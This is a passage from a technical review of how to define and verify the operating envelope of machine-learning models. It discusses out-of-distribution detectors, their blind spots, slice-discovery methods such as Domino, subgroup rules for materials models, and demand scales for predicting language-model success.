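A similar method can produce an envelope in variables that engineers already use. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start with recorded operating conditions, each a list of named quantities such as altitude and speed. They place a hill on each record xᵢ,

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)),

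where Σᵢ sets the hill's width in each direction, and combine the hills into

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − αₙ(x)).

If two records each contribute 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, α is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. A condition is inside the envelope if α reaches a limit that the team sets by conformal prediction on held-out records. Engineers can also supply examples of conditions that must stay outside, and the program then narrows the hills that reach them until α is low enough at each one.

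The team tested the method on a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions by climbing or descending. They built the envelope from 622,110 recorded states and compared it with the system's known envelope at a million test points, some inside the known envelope and some outside. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the known envelope. But at the limit set by conformal prediction, it accepted only 59% of the points inside, because the recorded states didn't cover large parts of the known envelope.

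In another test, the team left one region out of the data. A convex hull of the remaining records wrongly accepted 55% of the held-out points from the missing region, while the kernel method accepted 4.2%. Supplying other points from the region as forbidden examples reduced the kernel method's rate to about 0.6%.

These tests compare one envelope with another and don't count a collision-avoidance model's mistakes. The method recovers the conditions that the data came from, which Christensen and colleagues say are not necessarily safe. The envelope therefore includes dangerous conditions that appear in the records and leaves out harmless ones that nobody recorded. In the terms used earlier, the method estimates the covered region but not the competence region.

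### Whether distance predicts error

Müller and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison of scores with accuracy. They trained nine classifiers on each of 32 tasks and tried nine scores on each classifier, for a total of 2,592 experiments. Each task left out one source of pictures, so a classifier might learn from photographs, paintings and sketches and then be tested on cartoons of the same kinds of object. They set the limit for each score to accept 95% of familiar pictures.

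Accuracy generally fell as the scores rose, so unfamiliar pictures were more likely to produce errors. The practical benefit varied greatly between collections. The table shows median results for nearest-neighbour distance and for confidence on four of the six collections. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, OfficeHome contains everyday objects, TerraIncognita contains wild animals photographed by automatic cameras, and SVIRO contains car interiors.

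| Collection and score | New pictures accepted | Accuracy gained by rejecting the rest | Accuracy compared with familiar pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, distance | 66% | +11 points | 0 points |
| PACS, confidence | 84% | +7 | −4 |
| OfficeHome, distance | 82% | +8 | −13 |
| OfficeHome, confidence | 84% | +8 | −12 |
| TerraIncognita, distance | 37% | +32 | −8 |
| TerraIncognita, confidence | 85% | +4 | −38 |
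| SVIRO, distance | 28% | +4 | 0 |
| SVIRO, confidence | 60% | +4 | 0 |

On PACS, a distance-based monitor restored the classifiers' accuracy to its level on familiar pictures by rejecting a third of the new ones. Neither distance nor confidence worked well on the animal photographs. Distance rejected 63% of them and still left accuracy 8 points below the level on familiar pictures, while confidence kept most of them but left accuracy 38 points below it.

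The monitor had the opposite problem with the car interiors, rejecting pictures that the classifiers handled almost as well as the ones it accepted. If accepting 28% of the pictures raises accuracy by 4 points, then accuracy on the rejected pictures was only about 4/0.72, or 6 points, lower than on the accepted ones. This is approximate, since medians from different tasks don't combine exactly.

A maker needs labelled pictures from each place to choose a better limit for it, because the trade-off between accuracy and rejections can't be measured without them. Müller and colleagues tried to avoid this need by using familiar pictures to convert each score into an estimated chance of error. They then accepted only pictures whose estimated chance of error was no higher than the classifier's error rate on familiar pictures. With one score based on features, this restored the accuracy seen on familiar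 pictures in most cases, though it rejected many pictures. For a few sources, accuracy still fell well below the target. Classifiers trained to cope with new sources were no more accurate on the accepted pictures than ordinary classifiers.

### Errors that a perfect detector would miss

Better detectors would solve only part of the problem. Guérin and colleagues asked how many errors a perfect detector would catch. They paired each of 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures with two networks, making 54 scenarios. Some sets showed kinds of object the network had never learned, others contained brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and the rest contained adversarial examples. The researchers knew which pictures were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that rejected all of those and accepted all the others.

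An out-of-distribution detector should work best on new kinds of object, because the network cannot classify them correctly and every rejection is justified. Even in this case, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the median scenario. When the pictures were altered or adversarial, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many pictures that the network had classified correctly.

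A perfect novelty detector accepts every familiar picture by definition, so it misses all the errors a network makes on them. The share of errors it misses depends heavily on the mix of pictures. Suppose a network gets 5% of 10,000 familiar pictures wrong and also meets 10,000 pictures of unknown objects, all of which count as errors. It makes 10,500 errors, and the detector misses 500 of them, or 4.8%. With only 100 pictures of unknown objects, the network makes 600 errors and the detector misses 83% of them. A benchmark with many unfamiliar inputs can therefore make a detector look far more protective than it would be in use, if such inputs are rare there.

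Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, and the comparison came out differently when they measured how well each one caught errors instead of how well it spotted unfamiliar pictures. A buyer who relied on published results for novelty detection might therefore pick the wrong detector. One simple improvement was to fit the detector without the training examples that the network gets wrong. For a detector that draws boxes around the training data in feature space, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% without a noticeable increase in false alarms.

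Newer work has found a modest role for distance. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, note that distance scores designed to spot novelty consistently predict errors worse than plain confidence does. Their explanation is that most of what these distances measure is how clearly an input belongs to one class, which confidence already reflects. So they removed the 512 directions in which the features vary most and measured the distance to the 100th nearest training example of the predicted class in the directions that remained. They converted the distance and the confidence into percentile scores, s_r and s_m, and combined them as

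S = w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r,

choosing the weight w on familiar data.

In tests on 385 pairings of a network with a changed test set, combining distance with confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as confidence alone in 382. In the other three, the difference was within the variation between random seeds. The gains were small where confidence already worked well, such as 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUC for two versions of the same network. They were largest on natural changes, such as unusual photographs and artistic renderings, which matter more to most users than artificial noise. Distance therefore adds some information about errors, but it works better as a supplement to confidence than as a boundary on its own.

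A detector can also rate unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than familiar ones. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict patients' survival from medical scans. When the scans were acquired differently, the models tended to predict a higher risk, which raised their raw scores. Detectors that treat high raw scores as a sign of familiarity could then accept the changed scans and flag the familiar ones.

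### Blind spots shared with the model

A detector that uses the model's own features can miss whatever the model has not learned to represent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The Mahalanobis distance separated pictures of dogs from pictures of the three trained classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so the two overlapped in its feature space.

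The invented X-ray model is an extreme case, because its features would record only whether the machine was portable or fixed. A sick patient scanned on a fixed machine would have the same features as the healthy patients scanned on it. The distance between them would be zero, so the detector would treat the sick patient's scan as familiar and accept the model's wrong answer.

Li and colleagues estimated how much of the problem lies in the features themselves by training simple classifiers to separate labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A real detector never has the unfamiliar examples in advance. Even with them, the classifiers made many mistakes on difficult datasets, and the team calls the remaining error irreducible. That is slightly too strong, because they allowed only flat boundaries in feature space and a curved one might do better.

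Irrelevant features can obscure useful ones. Keeping only the most helpful directions improved the Mahalanobis distance's AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar data, and the best directions for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others. Larger models and more training data did not remove the problem.

A maker can build an out-of-distribution detector that doesn't depend on the model. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into a model from separate ones wrapped around it, which can check properties the model ignores. But those properties may not affect whether the model's output is correct. In the runway study, the separate covered-region monitor rejected many noisy pictures that the model had processed correctly.

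Separate detectors can have their own blind spots. Hodge and colleagues point out that two objects with very different meanings may have similar shapes and textures. Christensen and colleagues leave neural-network detectors out of their comparison, noting that each would need its own operating envelope.

### No agreed edge

Another objection is that "out of distribution" has no definite meaning. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare it to the puzzle of how many grains you can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Many benchmarks count a picture as unfamiliar if its label is missing from the training list. By that rule, an "African bush elephant" can be unfamiliar to a network that has learned "African elephant".

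In one study, researchers sorted a large collection of pictures by how much their content and style differed from ImageNet, with eight levels for each. For most detectors, the AUC rose by nearly 40 percentage points between the smallest and largest differences in content. A published detection score therefore depends heavily on how different the test pictures were from ImageNet. Some detectors also reacted to style on computer-generated pictures with extreme styles, such as paper cut-outs, even though a classifier might still recognise the object.

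Guérin and colleagues reply that nobody needs to settle the question. Once someone has labelled a case, they argue, researchers can tell whether the model got it right, so researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. Hodge and colleagues make a related complaint, that some authors treat "familiar" as if it meant "safe".

Judging detectors by the model's errors gives a clear test of each one, but it doesn't show the maker where to put the boundary in a new place. Schultz and colleagues say that a model's domain has no unique definition, and they try four, based on chemistry, single errors, grouped errors and the quality of the model's own uncertainty estimates. Each can lead to a different cutoff. The definitions based on errors also require measured outcomes for materials unlike the training set, which laboratories often don't have.

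### A boundary that nobody can read

People use envelopes to make decisions before they switch a system on. An airline decides which airports its aircraft can serve, a hospital decides which scanner to buy, and a regulator decides which tests to require. A statement such as "the 100th nearest training example must be within 14.2 units, in a space of 512 dimensions" helps with none of these decisions, because nobody can translate it into kinds of weather or patient, and no instrument on the runway or in the scanner room measures that distance. The condition can be checked only once the input exists, which for a landing camera may be a few hundred metres before touchdown.

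The loss is smaller when the input is available in advance. A metallurgist can enter the composition of a proposed alloy and get its density score before anyone melts the metal. A hospital can run last year's scans through a product's detector and count the rejections, without any diagnoses. It can then estimate how often the product would refuse to answer, as long as next year's patients resemble last year's. The staff still won't know which patients to send elsewhere, or how often the answers it does give will be wrong.

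A boundary in the network's own feature space moves whenever the maker retrains the network, so the hospital's count may be out of date after an update. The density score that Schultz and colleagues use depends only on the training inputs, so it stays the same if the maker fits a different model to the same data. It therefore can't reflect any difference between the two models' errors.

Defining the envelope by named quantities restores some of its readability. With the method of Christensen and colleagues, a flight planner could enter an expected altitude and speed before take-off, and a computer could check whether the combination is inside the envelope. The boundary could not be printed in a manual, because it is computed from the sum of hundreds of thousands of hills. This method works well for collision avoidance, where the model's inputs are quantities such as relative altitude and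 climb rate. For a model that reads camera images, every picture taken at the same values of the named quantities would get the same result, so the envelope would still have cells like those of the written envelope, only smaller and more numerous.

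## Automated search for describable groups of failures

To write an envelope that people can read, a maker can start from the model's mistakes. If many of them fall in a group that someone can describe, such as "pictures taken at dusk", the maker can exclude that group from the envelope. A slice is a subset of the data on which researchers measure a model's error rate, and slice discovery algorithms search for slices with many errors.

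### Good averages that hide a failing group

A label such as "fracture" covers several kinds of case, and a good average can hide poor results on one of them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). One of their examples is a network that detects hip fractures in pelvic X-rays with an AUC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures in the test data by location and appearance. The network found 98.1% of them overall, but only 91.1% of the cervical fractures (those in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the subtle ones. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but, going by these percentages, about 7 of the 12 that the network missed.

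The gap was wider in a network that detects collapsed lungs. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one. This fits the shortcut described earlier, in which a model relies on the drain. In the test data, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain.

Neither cervical fractures nor patients without drains would make a useful exclusion. A doctor who knows that a fracture is cervical has already found it. Anyone can see whether a patient has a drain, but an envelope limited to patients with drains would mostly cover people whose collapsed lung had already been treated.

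Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding such groups. Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label them, but they may leave some out. An auditor can look through the errors for a pattern, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing drains, but rare patterns are easy to overlook. A program can also cluster the cases by the network's internal numbers and compare the clusters' error rates. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error one. It failed on bone and joint X-rays. The network's AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease, but the high-error and low-error clusters contained nearly equal shares of each.

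Guidance for pathology follows the first approach. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises defining relevant subsets, such as patient groups and scanner types, and testing each one separately. This requires a record of which subsets each case belongs to. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures don't always correspond to the properties developers have recorded.

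In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs and tested it on X-rays from the NIH. Its AUC was 0.835 overall and stayed between 0.82 and 0.86 when they divided the patients by age, sex or X-ray beam direction. They then grouped the images by how their content was spread between broad shading and fine detail. For images with an unusual spread, the AUC was 0.645.

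That group pools every cluster with fewer than ten images, so its members may have little in common except being unusual. Across three conditions and three outside collections, performance on the equivalent group was worse than average in seven tests and better in two. The researchers found no visible or demographic difference that readily explained the results. A computer could check a new X-ray for an unusual profile, but the maker would have no plain description to put in the envelope.

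### How Domino finds and names a slice

Some algorithms also try to describe the groups of failures they find. Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does this in three steps. Suppose a bird classifier was trained on pictures in which most birds were in front of the sky, so it also reports birds in pictures of empty sky.

Domino embeds each test picture as a list of numbers, using a network such as CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures. CLIP can also embed a phrase as a list of the same length, and it gives similar lists to pictures and phrases with similar meanings.

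**Slice.** Domino then sorts the pictures into clusters by content, true label and the classifier's answer together. It looks for the clusters that maximise

Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(z_i | S_j) · P(y_i | S_j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ.

For picture i, z_i is the list of numbers, y_i is the true label and ŷ_i is the classifier's answer. P(S_j) is the share of pictures in cluster j. Each cluster has a bell-shaped distribution of content and its own mix of true labels and classifier answers. Pictures of empty sky that the classifier labelled as birds tend to end up in one cluster because their content, true labels and classifier answers are alike.

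The exponent γ sets how much labels and answers count relative to content. Suppose the classifier answered "bird" for 90% of the pictures in cluster A and 10% of those in cluster B. If it answers "bird" for a new picture, that answer favours A by 9 to 1 when γ is 1, and by about 3.5 billion to 1 when γ is 10, the value used in the Domino experiments. With a small γ, labels and answers would probably have little effect, because hundreds of numbers represent each picture's content.

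**Describe.** Finally, Domino averages the lists of the pictures in a cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase t whose list z_t best matches the result:

argmax over t of z_t · (z̄_slice − z̄_class).

In the example, the subtraction removes whatever the empty skies share with other pictures without birds, so the remainder should match a phrase such as "sky".

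To measure how often this works, the team built 1,235 tests in which a model was known to do badly on at least one group. The tests used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The group was rare in training, broke a correlation in the training data, or had many wrong labels. In some tests the team simulated the model's answers and scattered all other errors at random, so there was probably no other describable group to find.

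Domino identified the known groups in 36% of the tests, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the group's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% of the tests with rare groups, 41% of those with broken correlations and 39% of those with wrong labels. The right name was in its top ten in about half of the tests.

A much simpler method, sorting the pictures by true label and the model's answer, did better on the broken correlations in photographs. This makes sense if a model relies heavily on a correlation, because most of its errors will then be on pictures that break the correlation.

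The choice of numbers in the first step also mattered. With real trained models, CLIP's numbers were nearly 15 percentage points more accurate for finding the groups in photographs than the classifier's own internal numbers. A classifier may never have learned to represent the property that its failures share, a limitation that also affects some out-of-distribution detectors. The difference was much smaller for broken correlations, since a classifier has to represent a property to rely on it. That may be why simple clustering worked for the chest drains.

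### Starting from a description, a concept or a few labels

The newer method in *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the descriptions. A language model lists situations that are likely to be hard for an object detector, such as a bicycle at night, and adds more from captions of sample images. A second model, which takes both images and text, scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits each description. The program keeps a description if errors become more frequent as the score rises. It kept the description of dumpsters that look like trucks, but rejected the one of very distant cars because errors showed no consistent trend with the score.

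The test for consistency is fairly lenient. The program fits a line to each of many overlapping groups of objects, some perhaps as small as five, and uses the steepest slope. With enough groups, one slope may be steep by chance. The team also tried a stricter version based on rank correlation, with a correction for testing many descriptions, and it performed about equally well.

To evaluate GH-ESD, three researchers examined the errors of several models on about 12,000 images and defined 21 failing groups for object detection. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours annotating these groups and 21 more for a related task. On average, 73% of the ten objects that GH-ESD ranked highest for each detection group belonged to that group, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. GH-ESD's 102 descriptions covered 90% of the known groups. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that determined which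 descriptions matched, had also helped generate them.

The team had also replaced the detectors' answers with correct ones for every object outside the known groups. This makes scoring cleaner, but it removes any failure the three researchers had not recognised. The 90% therefore doesn't measure how many unknown failures GH-ESD would find. Some of its descriptions would also be hard to use in an envelope, because an operator who can check whether it is night can still hardly know in advance where a dumpster will look like a truck.

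*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses models that first predict named properties, such as a bird's size and the background, and then derive the answer from them. It groups the errors by the properties responsible. On a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds, the model got about 80% of the landbirds on water right, so excluding all of them would discard about four right answers for every error. Researchers often treat them as the failing group because most landbirds in the dataset appear on land. CB-SLICE traced one set of errors to landbirds that the model had wrongly labelled "medium size", a property that belongs almost entirely to waterbirds in this dataset.

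The same study shows that a group's top-ranked pictures can make the whole group look purer than it is. For one type of model on this dataset, 62% of the top ten pictures in Domino's best-matching groups belonged to the known failing groups, but only 24% of all the pictures in those groups did. For CB-SLICE, the figures were 83% and 76%. These scores also depend on the set-up, since the GH-ESD study used the same bird dataset and gives Domino a top-ten score of 100%. A drawback of Konforti and colleagues' method is that someone has to supply a list of named properties complete enough to describe the failures.

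People can also guide the search. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to online comments that a model must classify as toxic or harmless. A person labels whether a comment belongs to a certain group, and the program chooses the next comment to label, usually one whose membership it can't predict confidently. For a group called "disagree", a small network learned to recognise members with 85.8% accuracy from 250 labels, about 2% of the 12,504 available.

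A simpler classifier reached only 81.0% on the same group, with 3,500 labels. Groups such as comments about women or Christians needed a few hundred labels, probably because the comments in each group share typical words. In the same set-up, "disagree" and "sad" barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. The method can save a great deal of labelling, but someone must first notice that a group exists. In this study, the groups came with the dataset.

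In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to anticipate every critical group. Their tool lets experts type a description of a suspected failure and see how an object detector performs on matching cases. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a program to write new test questions that a model is likely to get wrong.

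### Whether people draw the right conclusion

A group of pictures produced by an algorithm may look convincing and still lead a person to exclude the wrong cases from the operating envelope. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students who had some knowledge of machine learning. The researchers trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and looked at aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

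For each kind of object, three methods each produced four groups of pictures, 60 groups in all. The first was Domino. The second, PlaneSpot, clusters pictures by the network's internal numbers and its confidence, and favours large groups with high error rates. The third drew pictures at random from those in which the network had missed the object.

Each student saw up to 20 pictures from each of 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced the groups. For each group, the student described where the network seemed to fail, marked the pictures that fitted the description, and rated how hard the description was to write. Three students saw each group, which gave 180 descriptions, or hypotheses.

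The researchers then looked for other pictures that fitted each hypothesis. They used CLIP to rank the available pictures, checked the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that matched. A hypothesis counted as correct if the network's accuracy on those pictures was more than 20 percentage points lower than on a sample of pictures of the same object. They evaluated only the 136 of 180 hypotheses that had at least 15 matching pictures, and 70 of those (51%) were correct.

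| Method | Correct hypotheses | Pictures that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Both algorithms had a statistically significant lead over random errors in the number of fitting pictures, but only Domino had one in correct hypotheses. The students found the groups from both algorithms easier to describe than the random errors, but about half of their conclusions with PlaneSpot were still wrong. The 35% for random errors is higher than one might expect, perhaps because some difficulties, such as a small or partly hidden object, show up in almost any sample of mistakes.

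Hypotheses that fitted more of the pictures in a group were no more likely to be correct. For the two algorithms combined, 61% of all hypotheses were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures. The correlation between the number of fitting pictures and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08, which is consistent with no relation.

The students also disagreed about how to describe the groups. All three gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the groups from the algorithms, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. Three engineers looking at the same evidence could therefore write three different exclusions.

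The study is small, and radiologists looking at X-rays might do better than students looking at photographs. The accuracy gaps are also approximate. When the researchers changed how CLIP searched for pictures matching five sample descriptions, the network's accuracy on the matches fell from 47% to 30%, though the main findings held under each search method they tried. The 20-point limit is strict, since a real drop of 15 points counted as a wrong hypothesis.

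### Why a convincing group can be a false lead

This probably happens because the algorithms select for errors. Suppose a network misses 20% of all giraffes, including 20% of those standing next to zebras. With 200 such pictures in the test data, it misses 40 of them. An algorithm that looks for similar pictures with many errors can easily display 20 of those 40. The viewer sees 20 giraffes with zebras, all missed, and concludes that zebras confuse the network. The description fits every picture shown, but the network misses giraffes just as often without zebras. The viewer can't see this because the display leaves out the 160 giraffes that the network found next to zebras.

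CB-SLICE builds its groups entirely from errors, so its output can't show how many correct answers fit the same description. To find out, the maker has to collect cases that fit the description, whether or not the model got them right, and measure the error rate on those.

Chance can also produce a misleading result, even if the program looks at all the cases. When it tries many properties, the largest difference in error rate it finds is often partly due to luck. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) measured this effect with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic language model. The researchers split the test questions in two, searched one part for properties linked to errors, and checked the results on the other.

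In one analysis, researchers tested 34 properties of questions about documents. For the property that stood out, error rates differed by 36 percentage points between questions with and without it, but on the second part of the data the difference was only 5 points. The first result had a p-value of 0.008, which would look convincing alone. But if none of 34 independent properties mattered, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one would have a p-value that low.

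Large real effects passed the check. The team built a set of 160 questions in which the model had to start from a project and find a code in a series of tables. It got 65% wrong when this took three lookups and 7.5% wrong when it took one. The difference was large in both parts of the data.

### What a search that finds nothing leaves open

Confirming a suspected failure may take only a few dozen new examples. Suppose a model's overall error rate is 5% and the maker suspects that it is 20% at dusk. The maker collects 50 new pictures taken at dusk and decides to exclude dusk if the model gets six or more wrong. If the true error rate at dusk were 5%, this would happen less than 4% of the time. If it were 20%, this would happen about 95% of the time. Confirming the failure is enough to justify the exclusion, even if the maker doesn't know why the model fails at dusk or what other failures it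 has.

Showing that no failing slice remains is far harder. In the earlier example with six attributes, establishing a 5% limit on the error rate in every cell took 241,664 error-free cases, and that covered only the listed attributes. A search uses far fewer cases and can miss real failures. The test data may contain no pictures taken in snow, for example. The program's numbers may not distinguish the failing cases from the others, or nobody may have proposed the right description. The errors may also be too scattered to form a group.

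Domino's benchmark gives a rough idea of how little a clean result means. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a describable failing group, and a search would find it 36% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the group exists falls only to

(0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5) = 39%.

The 36% comes from artificial tests, and a real search could do better or worse, possibly much worse for moderate differences. Repantis and colleagues confirmed no patterns in two public sets of questions. They then simulated searches of the same size with one real pattern built in. When the pattern raised the error rate by 10 percentage points, their procedure confirmed it in less than 4% of the simulations. It found the pattern about 80% of the time only when the increase reached about 36 percentage points on one set and 46 on the other. Their procedure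 was strict to avoid false leads, and a looser one would have found more real patterns along with more false ones.

Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give people "a false sense of security". They advise model developers to keep running ordinary tests on representative data.

### Searching again with fresh data

A maker could reply that no single search has to find everything. The maker can exclude or repair what the first search finds, collect fresh data and search again, so that the remaining error keeps falling.

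There is some evidence that finding a failing group can help developers improve a model. GH-ESD identified bicycles partly hidden by a person as a failing group, and its developers trained a detector further with extra weight on such cases. The detector's average precision for all bicycles, a standard score out of 100, rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Further training on bicycle pictures without the extra weight raised it only to 28.6. This kind of repair avoids narrowing the envelope, but it produces a new model, so the maker has to check the old exclusions again.

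How many failing groups repeated searches can find depends on whether the method is able to detect all of them. If every search had an independent 36% chance of finding each group, about 11% of the groups would remain unfound after five searches (0.64⁵). If instead the method could never find one group in five, and each search found 45% of the other remaining groups, the first search would still find 36% of all groups. However, 24% would remain unfound after five searches, and at least 20% would remain however many more were run. Using different methods, or data from new places, could reveal some of the groups that the first method always misses.

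The maker can also measure progress without finding every group, by testing the model after each round of exclusions on a new random sample of the cases still inside the envelope. The error rate on that sample estimates the remaining error rate, including errors that fit no description. If the model makes no errors in 3,000 such cases, its average error rate inside the envelope is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Each round needs a new sample because if the maker keeps adjusting the exclusions until the model passes on the same cases, the result will look better than it should, for the same reason that the 36-point difference did.

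Even a random sample measures only average performance on the current mix of cases. A group that makes up one case in 10,000 would be missing from about three-quarters of samples of 3,000 cases. If that group became common after the system moved to another hospital, the model could fail on many patients of a kind that every earlier search and sample had missed.

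## Ways to bring the description and the competence region closer

A model's maker can start with a wide envelope, search for failures, and remove the parts where it finds them. It can also look for conditions under which the model does especially well and include only those in the envelope. Other approaches change the model, add a check on its internal features, or change the environment where the system operates.

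### Rules that mark out low error

Subgroup discovery finds simple descriptions of unusual parts of a dataset. Sutton, Boley and colleagues (2020) used it in *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science* to find where a model's errors are small. Their models predict the stability of crystalline oxides of aluminium, gallium and indium that might serve as transparent conductors in touch screens.

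Each rule joins limits on single properties with "and". The search looks for the rule with the highest

impact = (s/k) · (average error on all k test materials − average error on the s materials that satisfy the rule).

The first factor, the rule's coverage, keeps a rule from scoring highest just because it fits two or three lucky cases. In the invented model that did worst on rainy nights, "daytime" covers half the cases and lowers the error rate from 5% to 2%, so its impact is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5 points. "Daytime and dry" scores only 1.0. Excluding just the rainy nights would score 2.0, but that would take the rule "daytime or dry", and rules of this kind can't use "or".

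The models represent each crystal by hundreds of numbers, up to 1,400, which mean little to a person. The rules therefore use a separate list of familiar properties, such as the lengths and angles of the unit cell (the block that repeats throughout a crystal). For a model called MBTR, the search found three conditions. The unit cell must have at least 50 atoms, the angle between its two longest sides must be at most 98.83°, and the average distance between neighbouring aluminium and oxygen atoms must be at most 2.06 ångströms.

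Sutton and colleagues searched for the rule in one part of the test data and measured its effect on the rest. They report that about 44% of the materials satisfied the rule, and that for these materials the average error fell from 14.2 to 7.6 meV per metal atom. They set a limit of 24.9 meV, half the typical energy gap between a material's most stable crystal form and the next one. The share of errors above this limit fell from 12.8% to 1.7%.

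By these figures, excluding 56% of the materials removed about 94% of the large errors. The three runway monitors together rejected 41% of the pictures and caught only 48% of the errors. The materials rule was still wasteful, since nearly four in five of the predictions it excluded were within the limit. That waste matters less in a search for new materials, where chemists can choose which candidates to examine next, than in a hospital, which can't choose its patients to suit the model.

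Two other models had almost the same average error as MBTR, but their rules were different and produced smaller gains. The error fell from 14.1 to 11.7 meV with 78% coverage for one, and from 14.7 to 10.2 meV with 52% coverage for the other. No useful rule was found for a fourth model, which used only each material's composition. Crystals with the same composition can have different energies, and that model's inputs were identical for such crystals.

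A rule can also help explain a model's weakness. One rule excluded crystals whose unit cell had a longest side more than 3.87 times its shortest. The model described each atom's surroundings only out to 10 ångströms. When the team extended this range to 30 ångströms, farther than the longest side of any unit cell in the data, the search no longer produced that condition.

The search has no single right answer. Foppa and Scheffler (2025) point out in *Coherent collections of rules describing exceptional materials identified with a multi-objective optimization* that many subgroups typically score almost equally well. The rules for MBTR and the other two models still reappeared in four or five of six splits of the data, which is fairly stable. Bauer, Benner and colleagues (2024) write in *Roadmap on Data-Centric Materials Science* that nobody had yet developed the method further to find outliers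 systematically or improve the models. They call finding a model's limits of validity arguably the biggest challenge for AI in the field.

A rule is also hard to read if the properties in it are. In *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models*, Panapitiya and Saldanha (2023) looked for limits on a model that predicts the solubility of molecules in water. They retrained it 1,000 times on random parts of the training data to find the molecules with large or erratic errors, then set 21 limits that tended to exclude such molecules. Together, the limits excluded 10.6% of the test molecules and lowered the root-mean-square error from 1.04 to 0.90. The error on the excluded molecules must have been about 1.8, twice that on the rest. A chemist can easily check a limit such as "at most six rings", but would need a program to check "ATS0p at most 127.37".

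### Rating what a question demands

People ask language models about almost any subject, so the models' makers need attributes that apply to every question. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) defines 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with a written description of every level. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

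The team then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each model, they trained a small program to predict success from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. These programs distinguished questions the model got right from those it got wrong with an average AUC of 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. A benchmark's average score gives every question the same prediction, so its AUC is 0.5.

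A language model that the team trained to predict success from the question text also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. The readable attributes therefore held up better than whatever features the language model used. According to the study's 2025 preprint, training the ratings-based program took 4 seconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to rate the questions, and training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

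At 0.75, the program still misorders a quarter of the pairs in which the model gets one question right and the other wrong. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands untested, much as a list of attributes produces cells with no test cases. The benchmarks also had few questions hard enough to challenge the best models, and even fewer would probably challenge newer ones.

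The same scales give each model an ability level, which could easily mislead someone writing an envelope. A model with an ability of 4 gets about half of the level 4 questions right. A small DeepSeek model with abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales got 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical question demands 2 or less on each scale. On a set of olympiad problems with demands around 4 and sometimes 5, it got 13.3%. An envelope for that model would have to stop well below its ability level.

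### Models that answer through named concepts

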